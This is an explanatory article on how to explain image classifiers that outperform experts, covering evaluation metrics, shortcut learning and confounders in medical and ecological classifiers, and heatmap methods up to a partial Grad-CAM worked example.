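# Explaining image classifiers that outperform experts, and what simplified explanations lose

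## What it means to explain a classifier that outperforms experts

An image classifier is a program that assigns images to categories, such as cancer or no cancer for a CT scan, or a species for a photograph of a plant. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Developers feed the network many images with known answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs match those answers. The trained network may work very well even though its developers have little idea which details of an image it depends on. The field of explainable AI tries to identify those details and describe them in a way people can understand.

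A specialist can usually help by judging whether a classifier's answer makes sense. This judgment is much less reliable when the classifier is superhuman, meaning that it beats qualified experts on a defined task with independently known answers, or does a task they cannot do. Such a classifier may depend on fine-grained evidence, which consists of small, diffuse or combined image details that no textbook lists, such as texture, spacing or slight shifts of colour. An explanation short enough for an expert to follow may leave out those details.

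### From pixels to a decision

To a computer an image is a grid of numbers. Software first rescales the grid to a fixed size and standardises the values, which can already remove fine detail. The network then passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the numbers that come out are its activations. From the last set of activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ a yes-or-no classifier forms a weighted sum:

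$$z = b + w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_n h_n$$

The raw score $z$, called the logit, can be any positive or negative number or zero. The logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it to a score between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 gives 0.5 and a logit of 2 gives about 0.88. With many categories, there is one logit for each, and a similar formula converts them to scores that add up to 1. Someone must then choose a threshold, and every image that scores above it counts as a positive.

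REDMOD, a pancreatic cancer model that Mayo Clinic announced in 2026, illustrates the usual measures. It scores CT scans that radiologists had originally read as normal. The test set held 63 patients later diagnosed with cancer and 430 controls, according to HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026). Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the classifier flags, was 73%, or 46 of the 63 (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Specificity, the share of controls that it does not flag, was 81.1%, which means about 81 false alarms. Nearly two in three flags were therefore false, and that share would be higher in any population where fewer than one person in eight goes on to develop the disease.

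Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82. Pairing each of the 63 future cancer patients with each of the 430 controls gives 27,090 pairs, and the patient had the higher score in about 22,200 of them.

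All of these figures measure outcomes and don't show how the classifier reached them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that rely on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the task is about. Relying on chest drains can raise the AUC just as real evidence would, but it doesn't help the classifier detect pneumothorax in patients who haven't been treated yet.

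### Ways of outperforming people

The clearest case is one where the classifier and the specialists do the specialists' own task and are scored against something other than specialists' opinion. Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection*, compared an AI system with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on the CT scans of 391 patients. Tissue examination and at least three years of follow-up established who had cancer. The system's AUC was 0.92 and the radiologists' was 0.88. The independent answers are essential because a classifier scored against a panel of radiologists can at best agree with the panel. The radiologists' AUC is a pooled figure, so the system outperformed them on average but may not outperform the best of them.

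Outperforming experts on one set of images does not show that a classifier outperforms them across a whole specialty. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, lists one comparison in which AI reached an AUC of 0.840 against a mean of 0.814 for 101 radiologists, and another in which it reached 0.830 against 0.930 for the radiologists who had read the same screens.

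Some tasks have no useful human score to compare a classifier with, because specialists cannot do them by looking at the image. For example, classifiers can identify a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray and sex from a photograph of the retina. A clinically useful example is predicting the molecular subtype of a breast tumour from ultrasound images, since pathologists normally determine the subtype from tissue. *The value of artificial intelligence in ultrasound imaging for predicting molecular subtypes* pooled studies of this task and found a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.82.

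REDMOD falls somewhere between these two cases. Radiologists could attempt the task, but there was no visible tumour to find. Two abdominal radiologists who read the same scans caught 38.9% of the cancers that were later diagnosed. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, they caught 23% and the model caught 68%. A gap in sensitivity is weak evidence by itself, since a reader can close it by calling more scans suspicious. REDMOD measures hundreds of features of tissue texture and structure, and it is one of the clearest examples of fine-grained evidence in medicine.

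A classifier can also exceed experts in breadth. No naturalist knows every species, but the autumn 2024 version of the model behind iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify wildlife sightings, covered 94,758 taxa. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* estimates the model's average accuracy at 90.7%. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a broader model, trained on 214 million images of about 952,000 taxa.

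A classifier can cover many species and still often be wrong, though. BioCLIP 2 picks the right species from about 100,000 candidates 54.5% of the time, according to *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026). Some of those species look identical in a single photograph, so some of the errors may be unavoidable. In a 2018 plant identification challenge, the best botanist named 96.7% of the test samples correctly and beat every machine, although *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025) notes that the machines could quickly list all the possible species, which people find very hard. When the organisers switched to tropical plants a year later, the best of the five botanists scored 67.5%, the weakest scored 15.4%, and the best machine scored about half as much as the top botanist, according to *Overview of LifeCLEF Plant Identification task 2019* (2025). Machines have improved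 a good deal since then, but the limits on what one person can know have not changed.

### Why an expert's approval is a weak test

An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well the explanation matches what the classifier computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

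Their example involves language models, but it also applies to image classifiers. A system could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation. So a measured improvement in people's work does not show that an explanation is faithful.

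This may be tolerable with an ordinary classifier. If the expert and the classifier rely on mostly the same evidence, an explanation that satisfies the expert is probably close to accurate. That assumption fails for a superhuman classifier, because the expert's own account probably leaves out whatever makes the classifier better. A faithful explanation of a REDMOD alarm would mark texture spread across a pancreas that looks healthy, and a radiologist could reasonably dismiss it as noise. The radiologist would much more readily accept an unfaithful explanation that marked a slightly widened duct, a familiar sign, so expert review would favor the wrong explanation.

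When an explanation looks odd, the classifier may have found something real, it may depend on a shortcut such as a scanner marking, or the explanation method may be misrepresenting the computation. Looking more closely at the picture will not show which of these is true, so an odd explanation is not by itself a sign of discovery.

There is some direct evidence that experts disregard correct output. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of children, some of whom had intussusception, in which the bowel folds into itself. The AI model had a sensitivity of 81.7%, against 49.7% for the radiologists working alone. With the model's help, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, but their sensitivity did not improve (47.6%). They apparently accepted the model's negative results and discounted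 its positive ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just three readers and measured trust in outputs rather than in explanations.

In practice, papers often lack even an expert's approval of their explanations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) states its main finding in its title. Papers without human testing typically offer performance figures and a few example outputs. The 2026 radiology review cites a survey of 490 deep learning studies, of which 179 used explanation methods and only one formally measured the quality of the explanations.

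A better test is whether the explanation predicts the classifier's behaviour. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines an explanation as a plain-language hypothesis from which one can forecast the model's output. Suppose developers train a classifier on cows in meadows and camels in deserts, and somebody proposes that it actually sorts meadows from deserts, not cows from camels. If so, it should label a cow in a desert "camel", which anyone can check. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies the same idea in an experiment where people study explanations of several predictions and then try to predict the classifier's answers on new images. The score depends on whether their predictions are correct rather than whether they liked the explanation. However, researchers use several proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing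 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

### The cost of brevity

A printout of all the classifier's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no person could use it. Explanations therefore also need compactness, which is how little they contain. It can be measured by, for example, the share of the image they keep or the number of concepts they use. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "pleural effusion" or "yellow legs". A simplified explanation, such as one heatmap, five concepts or one sentence, keeps only part of what drives the output.

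*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, separates correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). A made-up example with the logit formula shows why the difference matters so much for superhuman classifiers. Let $b = -4$. Two signs that every radiologist knows add 1 each to the logit, and 300 tiny texture measurements add 0.01 each, or 3 in total. The logit is then $-4 + 2 + 3 = 1$, the probability is 0.73, and the classifier flags the scan. Suppose an explanation lists the five largest contributions. The two familiar signs come first and look decisive, and the three texture measurements after them seem negligible. Every item is correct, but the list omits the other 297 texture measurements, which together add 2.97. Without them, the logit is $-1.97$ and the probability is about 0.12,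 so the classifier would not have flagged the scan.

How often real classifiers behave like this is an empirical question. Jacovi and Goldberg think some loss is unavoidable because an explanation is an approximation. They recommend grading how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful in general.

### Who is asking, and what they need

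How much a simplified explanation can acceptably leave out depends on the question. A clinician with a patient's scan, or an ecologist with an unexpected sighting, wants to know why the classifier gave this answer for this image. They need a local explanation, which covers a single prediction. The most familiar kind is the heatmap (or saliency map), an overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the output.

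Developers need to know how the model works in general, which a global explanation describes. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a well-known case that involved hospital records rather than images. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, with an AUC of 0.857, gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died as a result. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. The distinction between local and global explanations is not rigid, and developers often build a general picture from many single cases. *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Wang, Karaman and colleagues, 2024) mentions chest X-ray heatmaps that revealed a dependence on the markers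 for the left and right side of the body.

Scientists also want the general picture, but they want it in order to learn anything new that the classifier has picked up about a disease or an organism. A summary that keeps only the familiar signs might be enough for a clinician, but it leaves out what scientists want to learn.

Regulators care most about when the classifier will fail. The principles that the American, Canadian and British device regulators issued in 2024 stress intended use, performance and limitations. The European Union's AI Act does not give patients a right to an explanation of an individual decision by a medical device. Explanations help predict failures only indirectly, by exposing shortcuts to test for. Trials on new patients, such as those in breast screening, are a better way to learn when the classifier will fail.

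Researchers can explain a classifier after training or design it to be readable from the start. Post-hoc explanations, the first kind, describe a model that is otherwise opaque. One form is the surrogate, a simpler model or rule that researchers fit to imitate the classifier. Sankaran calls a model that is readable by design a glass box. An example is a formula with few terms, from which a person can work out the prediction by hand. Most AI tools in radiology are opaque, so post-hoc methods dominate there. Readable models could avoid unfaithful explanations, though whether they are less accurate is disputed. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be checked. Researchers once made this claim about attention, a mechanism that assigns weights to parts of the input, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's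 reasoning.

For a classifier that outperforms experts, the work runs roughly in this order:

1. Check what the classifier responds to that experts miss.
2. Locate the evidence in the image with heatmaps.
3. Find features inside the network and name them.
4. Edit images to see which changes alter the output.
5. Turn the observations into hypotheses, test them, and teach experts the ones that hold up.
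6. Measure what the simplified explanation has lost.
7. Try a model that is readable by design.
8. Study what experts do with the explanations.
9. Decide whether to deploy.

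## Checking what the classifier sees that experts do not

Before producing heatmaps to explain a classifier's advantage over specialists, developers need to show that the advantage holds up in a fair comparison. They also need to find out whether the extra accuracy comes from the disease or organism itself or from something that happened to accompany it in the training data, such as a scanner marking. Most of this work consists of ordinary experiments on images and labels, and people can do much of it without access to the network's internals.

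### Making the comparison fair

The labels must not depend on the experts' reading of the images. In the pancreatic cancer comparison, they came from tissue examination and follow-up. When the task is to identify a gene mutation from a microscope slide, they can come from a laboratory test. Species photographs are harder to label independently, because a name that a naturalist gave from the same photograph doesn't qualify. The label has to come from a specimen, DNA or other evidence not in the photograph.

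The experts should then attempt the same task on the same images, even when it seems impossible for people. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. They describe a tacit belief among radiologists that nobody can do this by eye. The belief is reasonable, but their experiments did not test radiologists. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say more carefully that radiologists cannot do the task, or at least are not trained for it. A network learns from the right answer to every one of many thousands of images, and radiologists get no such feedback about race. A stricter test would give them labelled examples and some practice first.

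### How a shortcut earns a high score

Suppose a developer pools 2,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A and half from hospital B. Pneumonia is present in 300 of A's images and 50 of B's. A classifier uses only the lettering in the corner of each image to identify the hospital, and gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low one. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.72 on the pooled images but 0.5 within either hospital.

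Zech and colleagues (2018) found that a pneumonia classifier exploited differences between hospitals in how common the disease was. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, mention that case and a skin cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The skin cancer classifier had learned to associate surgeons' ink markings with melanoma, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) reported that COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts. In ecology, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that classifiers for camera-trap photographs made many more mistakes at locations absent from the training data, where the backgrounds were unfamiliar.

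Developers now plan in advance for confounders, which are factors linked to both the image and the label. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a study protocol for a prostate biopsy classifier, treats the scanner as a confounder. Different clinics sampled patients in different ways and used different scanners, so a network could learn that slides with a certain look tend to contain higher-grade cancer. It would then score too high on validation slides with the same imbalance and do badly on slides without it.

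This is why researchers test on external data, from hospitals or sites that contributed nothing to training. The classifier in the example above would drop to about 0.5 at a third hospital with its own style of lettering. A drop alone is hard to interpret because, as Makino and colleagues point out, a change of institution is realistic but leaves it unclear which information in the images changed. To find the cause, researchers have to test suspected confounders one by one or remove known parts of the signal.

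### Reading race from X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues did both, and their study remains a good model of the procedure. They defined race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race. They trained standard networks to predict it from three large collections of chest X-rays, and tested each network on held-out patients from the same collection and on the other two collections. The AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on the same collection and 0.91 to 0.98 on the others, depending on the collections and the racial group. Networks for chest CT reached 0.87 and 0.90 on external scans, and a network for mammograms reached 0.81 on held-out patients.

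They then asked how well one could predict race without the image, using only facts that might differ between groups:

| Information used | AUC without the image | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 | above 0.95 |

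None of these performs nearly as well as the image network. The AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body-mass index, and was about 0.94 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine also did well, which suggests that the networks don't rely on differences between scanners.

When the researchers trained a network on data in which the racial groups had equal distributions of disease, its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the 0.61 in the table suggests, although balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may account for part of the drop. Recorded facts also capture only roughly what an image shows. Body-mass index is a single number, while an X-ray shows how fat, muscle and bone are distributed. The AUC of 0.55 for body-mass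 index rules it out as the explanation, but body shape could still play a part.

The third set of experiments removed parts of the image. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, where broad waves carry large shapes and narrow waves carry fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad waves, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps the narrow ones. The networks performed well on low-pass images until the blurring was severe. They also did well on high-pass images so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Removing the brightest pixels to hide bone density still left AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, although some bone may have remained. Reducing the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance.

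Masking gave no clear location either. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that heatmaps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

The signal is therefore spread across the X-ray and repeated in many parts of it, which makes it hard to explain simply. A heatmap that marked one square could be correct about that square and still leave the reader believing that the rest of the image didn't matter. The researchers could not identify any feature that accounted for the predictions.

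### Whether confounders explain the result

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tried the same task on echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, another medical centre. The AUC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race.

They then manipulated the training data. In one version, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women, so a network that can recognise sex could use it to predict race. As the researchers varied the imbalance in sex or age, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and at the extreme it approached the network's AUC for predicting sex or age directly. Making race a clue to sex or age barely changed how well the networks predicted sex or age. A model given only the patients'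 other illnesses, and no video, predicted whether a patient was white with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos.

This shows that a network can predict race by way of age, sex or illness, and that these factors could explain all of the weak performance on echocardiograms. It doesn't show that they explain the X-ray results, where predictions from a similar set of recorded facts scored 0.65 and predictions from the images scored above 0.95. Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their findings to other kinds of imaging. The best reading of the two studies is that the obvious confounders don't explain race prediction from X-rays, but unrecorded ones might. Because race is a social category, some indirect link of this kind must exist, and whether to call it a "shortcut" or "real signal" depends partly on how those terms are defined.

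A related question is whether a network trained to detect disease uses race. A common test freezes the trained network, replaces its final layer and trains the new layer to predict race from the existing activations. Glocker and colleagues showed that success on this test doesn't establish that the disease classifier relies on race. On one chest X-ray collection, the activations of a disease classifier gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for race. The activations of a network trained on everyday photographs rather than X-rays gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those of a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. The information was available in all three cases, but the test didn't measure whether the disease classifier's original final layer gave it any weight. A negative result would have been informative, because a classifier cannot use information that its activations don't contain.

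Another check is to resample the test set until the racial groups match in age and in how common each disease is. Of the X-rays that showed disease in the original test set, the classifier wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' and 20% of white patients' as "no finding". On the resampled set both figures were 20%, so the gap came from the composition of the test set. After resampling, however, the classifier still detected fewer cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, 72% against 78% in white patients.

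### Comparing what networks and radiologists use

What a filtering experiment shows depends on which images researchers filter. If they filter only the test images, a drop in performance means either that the trained network relied on the missing detail or that it performed poorly on blurred images because it wasn't trained on any. If they filter the training images too, the result shows whether the remaining information is enough for the task. The race study trained its networks on filtered images, so its results are better evidence of what information X-rays contain than of what the original networks used.

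Makino and colleagues did both with mammograms and put radiologists through the same test. They transformed each image into waves and multiplied the strength of each wave by

$$M(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(u,v)^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the wave's horizontal and vertical frequencies, $D$ is its distance from zero frequency and $D_0$ is the cutoff. A wave at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength and finer waves keep less, so lowering $D_0$ blurs the image more. They used nine levels, from no filtering to severe blur. Ten radiologists read 720 breast screening exams. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a random level, since someone who had already seen a sharp version might remember it. Five copies of a network, each trained from a different random start, read every exam at every level.

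The radiologists' results therefore had gaps, which the researchers filled with a statistical model. The probability that reader $r$ calls breast $n$ malignant at filter level $s$ is

$$p = \sigma(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $b_g$ is the baseline for lesion type $g$, $\mu_n$ covers how suspicious that breast looks in general and $\nu_{r,g}$ covers the reader's habits. What remains, $\gamma_{s,g}$, is the effect of the blur itself. The researchers also measured how far apart the predictions for malignant and non-malignant breasts were.

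For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, blurring hurt both radiologists and networks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and less able to separate malignant from non-malignant cases. When the researchers pooled the two types of lesion, this difference disappeared, so the networks looked much more like the radiologists than they were.

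In a second experiment, seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those regions reduced the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks relied on fine detail scattered across areas that the radiologists had not marked as suspicious.

When the researchers trained new networks on blurred images, those networks separated malignant from non-malignant soft tissue lesions about as well as the originals. The fine detail had influenced the original networks, but their accuracy did not depend on it. A faithful explanation of the original networks would have to include that detail, but a scientist who took it for a newly discovered sign of cancer would probably be wrong. The test set contained only about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, so the experiment could have missed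 a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that researchers can test whether some evidence accounts for a classifier's advantage over experts by removing that evidence, retraining the classifier, and checking whether the advantage shrinks.

Fine detail in mammograms may matter more for cancers that are not yet visible. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 radiologists high-pass images, with some of the coarse structure removed. Two of the four filter strengths improved the radiologists' performance on apparently normal mammograms from women who developed cancer two to three years later. Oddly, these were the weakest and the second strongest filters, and the other two reduced performance overall. If the finding holds up, some of what experts miss is information they could use once the distracting structure is removed.

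### Shortcuts that work in every hospital

Some of the boldest claims of superhuman perception come from pathology, where classifiers appear to detect gene mutations from ordinary tissue slides. Pathologists cannot do this by eye, so they send samples for molecular analysis. A group led by Thomas Serre at Brown University tested the claim for KRAS, a gene whose mutations drive about 20% of lung cancers. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Explainable AI busts open black boxes* describes how the group built a test with verifiable answers. The researchers used a laser to cut small clusters of cells out of lung tumours and analysed each cluster molecularly to learn whether it carried the mutation. They trained a network on these clusters, then showed it a slide containing many of them and had it classify each one.

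The network's predictions were guesses, and often wrong. On ordinary slides it identified the mutation correctly most of the time, apparently by using other features of the tissue. The institute cites signs of inflammation, which are only weakly linked to the mutation. Each slide has a single label, so a network can get that label right using any tissue on the slide. Requiring predictions at a finer scale prevents this. However, one network's failure on one set of samples does not prove that the mutation leaves no visible trace.

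Results for other genes and cancers vary widely. The review *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and "copilots" in cancer pathology* describes a classifier for EGFR, another gene that drives lung cancer, which Campanella and colleagues built from 8,461 slides. Its AUC was 0.847 on internal data, 0.870 at outside centres, and 0.890 in a silent trial, where it ran on new patients without affecting their care. KRAS mutations have been harder to predict. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* cites one classifier with an AUC near 0.60 and another whose performance fell when researchers moved it from American data to data from a hospital in Seoul. In pancreatic cancer, *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations* reports external AUCs above 0.70 for its best models and calls the signal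 measurable but limited.

A good external result, such as the one for EGFR, rules out shortcuts specific to one hospital's scanner or staining, but not shortcuts based on biological associations that hold at every hospital. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a defect in DNA repair. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* found that classifiers predicted both BRAF mutations and MSI well enough for clinical use on a large external group of colorectal cancer patients. A classifier that recognised only MSI would also have predicted BRAF mutations fairly well on those patients.

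The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* describes a 2026 study that tested classifiers for shortcut learning on more than 8,000 samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers assessed the classifiers within subgroups, such as patients whose tumours all had microsatellite instability (MSI), where MSI cannot help to tell one patient from another. They also compared the classifiers with the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. On some tasks the classifiers were right just over 80% of the time and grade alone was right about 75% of the time, so most of the classifiers' seemingly superhuman performance on those tasks could be matched with information pathologists already had.

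Any claim that rests on external data should include this kind of baseline. *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026) describes a model that predicts the mix of mutation patterns in a tumour from its slide. On an outside group of patients, the typical match between predicted and actual mixes was 0.65 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The paper presents this as evidence that the links between tissue and genes are real rather than artefacts of one dataset. That is reasonable up to a point, but if most tumours have similar mixes, predicting the average mix for every patient could also score well, so the figure means little without that score for comparison.

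Whether such a shortcut is a problem depends on what the classifier is used for. A hospital that uses it to decide which samples to test first may not care whether it detects the mutation or something that reliably accompanies it, as long as the two keep occurring together. Used this way, the EGFR classifier could reduce the number of rapid molecular tests by up to 43%. But a scientist who wants to know what a mutation does to tissue needs to know which of the two the classifier detects. An explanation that labelled the highlighted tissue "BRAF mutation" would be false if the classifier was responding to MSI.

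### Baselines and traps for species classifiers

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts from wildlife photographs. LENS, a public tool from Serre's group, shows which features a network relies on for each category. For bees, these include flower petals as well as wings and abdomens. The training photographs mostly showed bees on or near flowers, so the network would probably struggle with a bee anywhere else.

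Bio-VQA, a 2026 benchmark, contains several checks that would also be useful in medicine. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* describes its 1.86 million questions about 217,000 images. The researchers tested 18 vision-language models, which are general-purpose systems that answer questions about pictures. For each task, they also calculated the score of a rule that doesn't use the image. Half of the pictures in the classification task show chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, so answering "Chordata" every time scores 0.50 at the level of phylum. Three models scored lower. In another task, models had to measure beetles using a scale bar. Giving one fixed size for each type of measurement was close enough 41% of the time, and 15 models did worse. They seem to have recalled a typical beetle size instead of measuring the beetle in the picture.

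Another check is to build a test in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. In one study, models had to decide whether two photographs showed the same individual animal, such as a particular leopard. For the hard version, the researchers chose pairs of different animals that looked as similar as possible in pose, lighting and background, and pairs of the same animal that looked as different as possible. A model that ignored the markings and judged by general resemblance would score below chance. Seventeen of the 18 models did, as did MegaDescriptor, a specialist system for recognising individual animals, which the researchers tested on zebras. A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because it shows that the model was consistently following the cue that the researchers had reversed.

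The benchmark also measures how much specialised training helps with fine distinctions. At the level of class (birds or mammals, for example), the best general model scored 0.73 and BioCLIP 2 scored 0.87. For the full scientific name, the best general model scored 0.27, while BioCLIP 2 was right just over half the time. The comparison favoured BioCLIP 2, because the pictures came from the collection it was trained on and it chose from a fixed list of names, while the other models had to produce the name themselves.

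Bio-VQA includes no human scores, so these results don't show whether any of the models beats a naturalist. The plant identification challenges of 2018 and 2019 did test botanists, and the best botanist won both times. Today's classifiers might win, but showing that would take a new contest, with photographs the classifiers had not trained on and species names confirmed by something other than the photographs. Including the reversed pairs would also be useful, because nobody has reported how field biologists do on them.

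## Locating the evidence with heatmaps

Removing parts of many images shows whether a classifier's accuracy depends on those parts. Heatmaps are the usual tool for finding out what mattered in a single image. Every heatmap method assigns a number to each pixel or region, which software turns into a colour. Methods compute the numbers differently, so they can produce quite different maps of the same prediction.

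### Covering parts of the image

The most direct method is occlusion. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used it to check whether a network had found an object or was relying on its surroundings. Software slides a grey square across the image in fixed steps and runs the classifier again at each position. If the logit is 2.0 for the full image and 0.5 with the square over the left lung, that position gets an importance of 1.5. A large square gives a coarser map than a small one, but a small square needs many runs and may hide too little to change the logit.

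Occlusion works badly when evidence is repeated. Suppose the logit is 3 when at least one of nine squares contains a certain signal and −3 when none does. If all nine contain it, covering any one leaves the logit at 3, so every square gets an importance of 0 and the map is blank. The networks that predicted race from chest X-rays came close to this, since removing any one of nine squares made little difference.

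The heatmap can also depend on what fills the square. Real lung images don't contain grey squares, so the output may change simply because the network never saw one in training. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixels, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) fills the gap with synthesised image content.

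LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, covers many regions at once. Software first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes copies of the image with random sets of superpixels greyed out (1,000 copies and 50 superpixels are common settings) and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally it fits a surrogate, a linear formula $g$ that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible, by minimising

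$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which superpixels are visible. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original image $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance. Each superpixel's coefficient in $g$ is its importance. To keep the result readable, the formula may use only a limited number of superpixels, such as 10.

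LIME works without access to the network's internals, and the error of the fit gives some idea of how faithful the surrogate is. Its weak point is the segmentation. *LIMEcraft* (2021), whose test images included skin lesions, reports that noise can greatly change the superpixels and therefore the areas LIME marks as relevant. The method is also biased towards sharp boundaries, so a tumour with a blurred edge, or a texture that runs through a whole organ, may not correspond to any superpixel.

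### Following the gradients

Developers who can see inside the network often use gradients instead. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one number changed slightly. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies this to the last convolutional layer of a network. The activations there form a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. For a class $c$ with logit $y^c$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, uses the averages as weights, and adds up the weighted maps:

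$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

A made-up example with a 2 × 2 grid shows the arithmetic. Two bird species both have a streaked breast, and species A also has a faint rusty tint on its flank. One feature map responds to the streaks, in the top left of the photograph, and the other to the tint, in the bottom right:

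$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The network averages each map, which gives 1 and 0.5. It computes the logit for species A as $4\times1+2\times0.5=5$ and the logit for species B as $4\times1-2\times0.5=3$. Each cell supplies a quarter of an average, so the gradients for species A are $4/4=1$ and $2/4=0.5$, and its heatmap is

$$L^A=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1\cdot A^1+0.5\cdot A^2\big)=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

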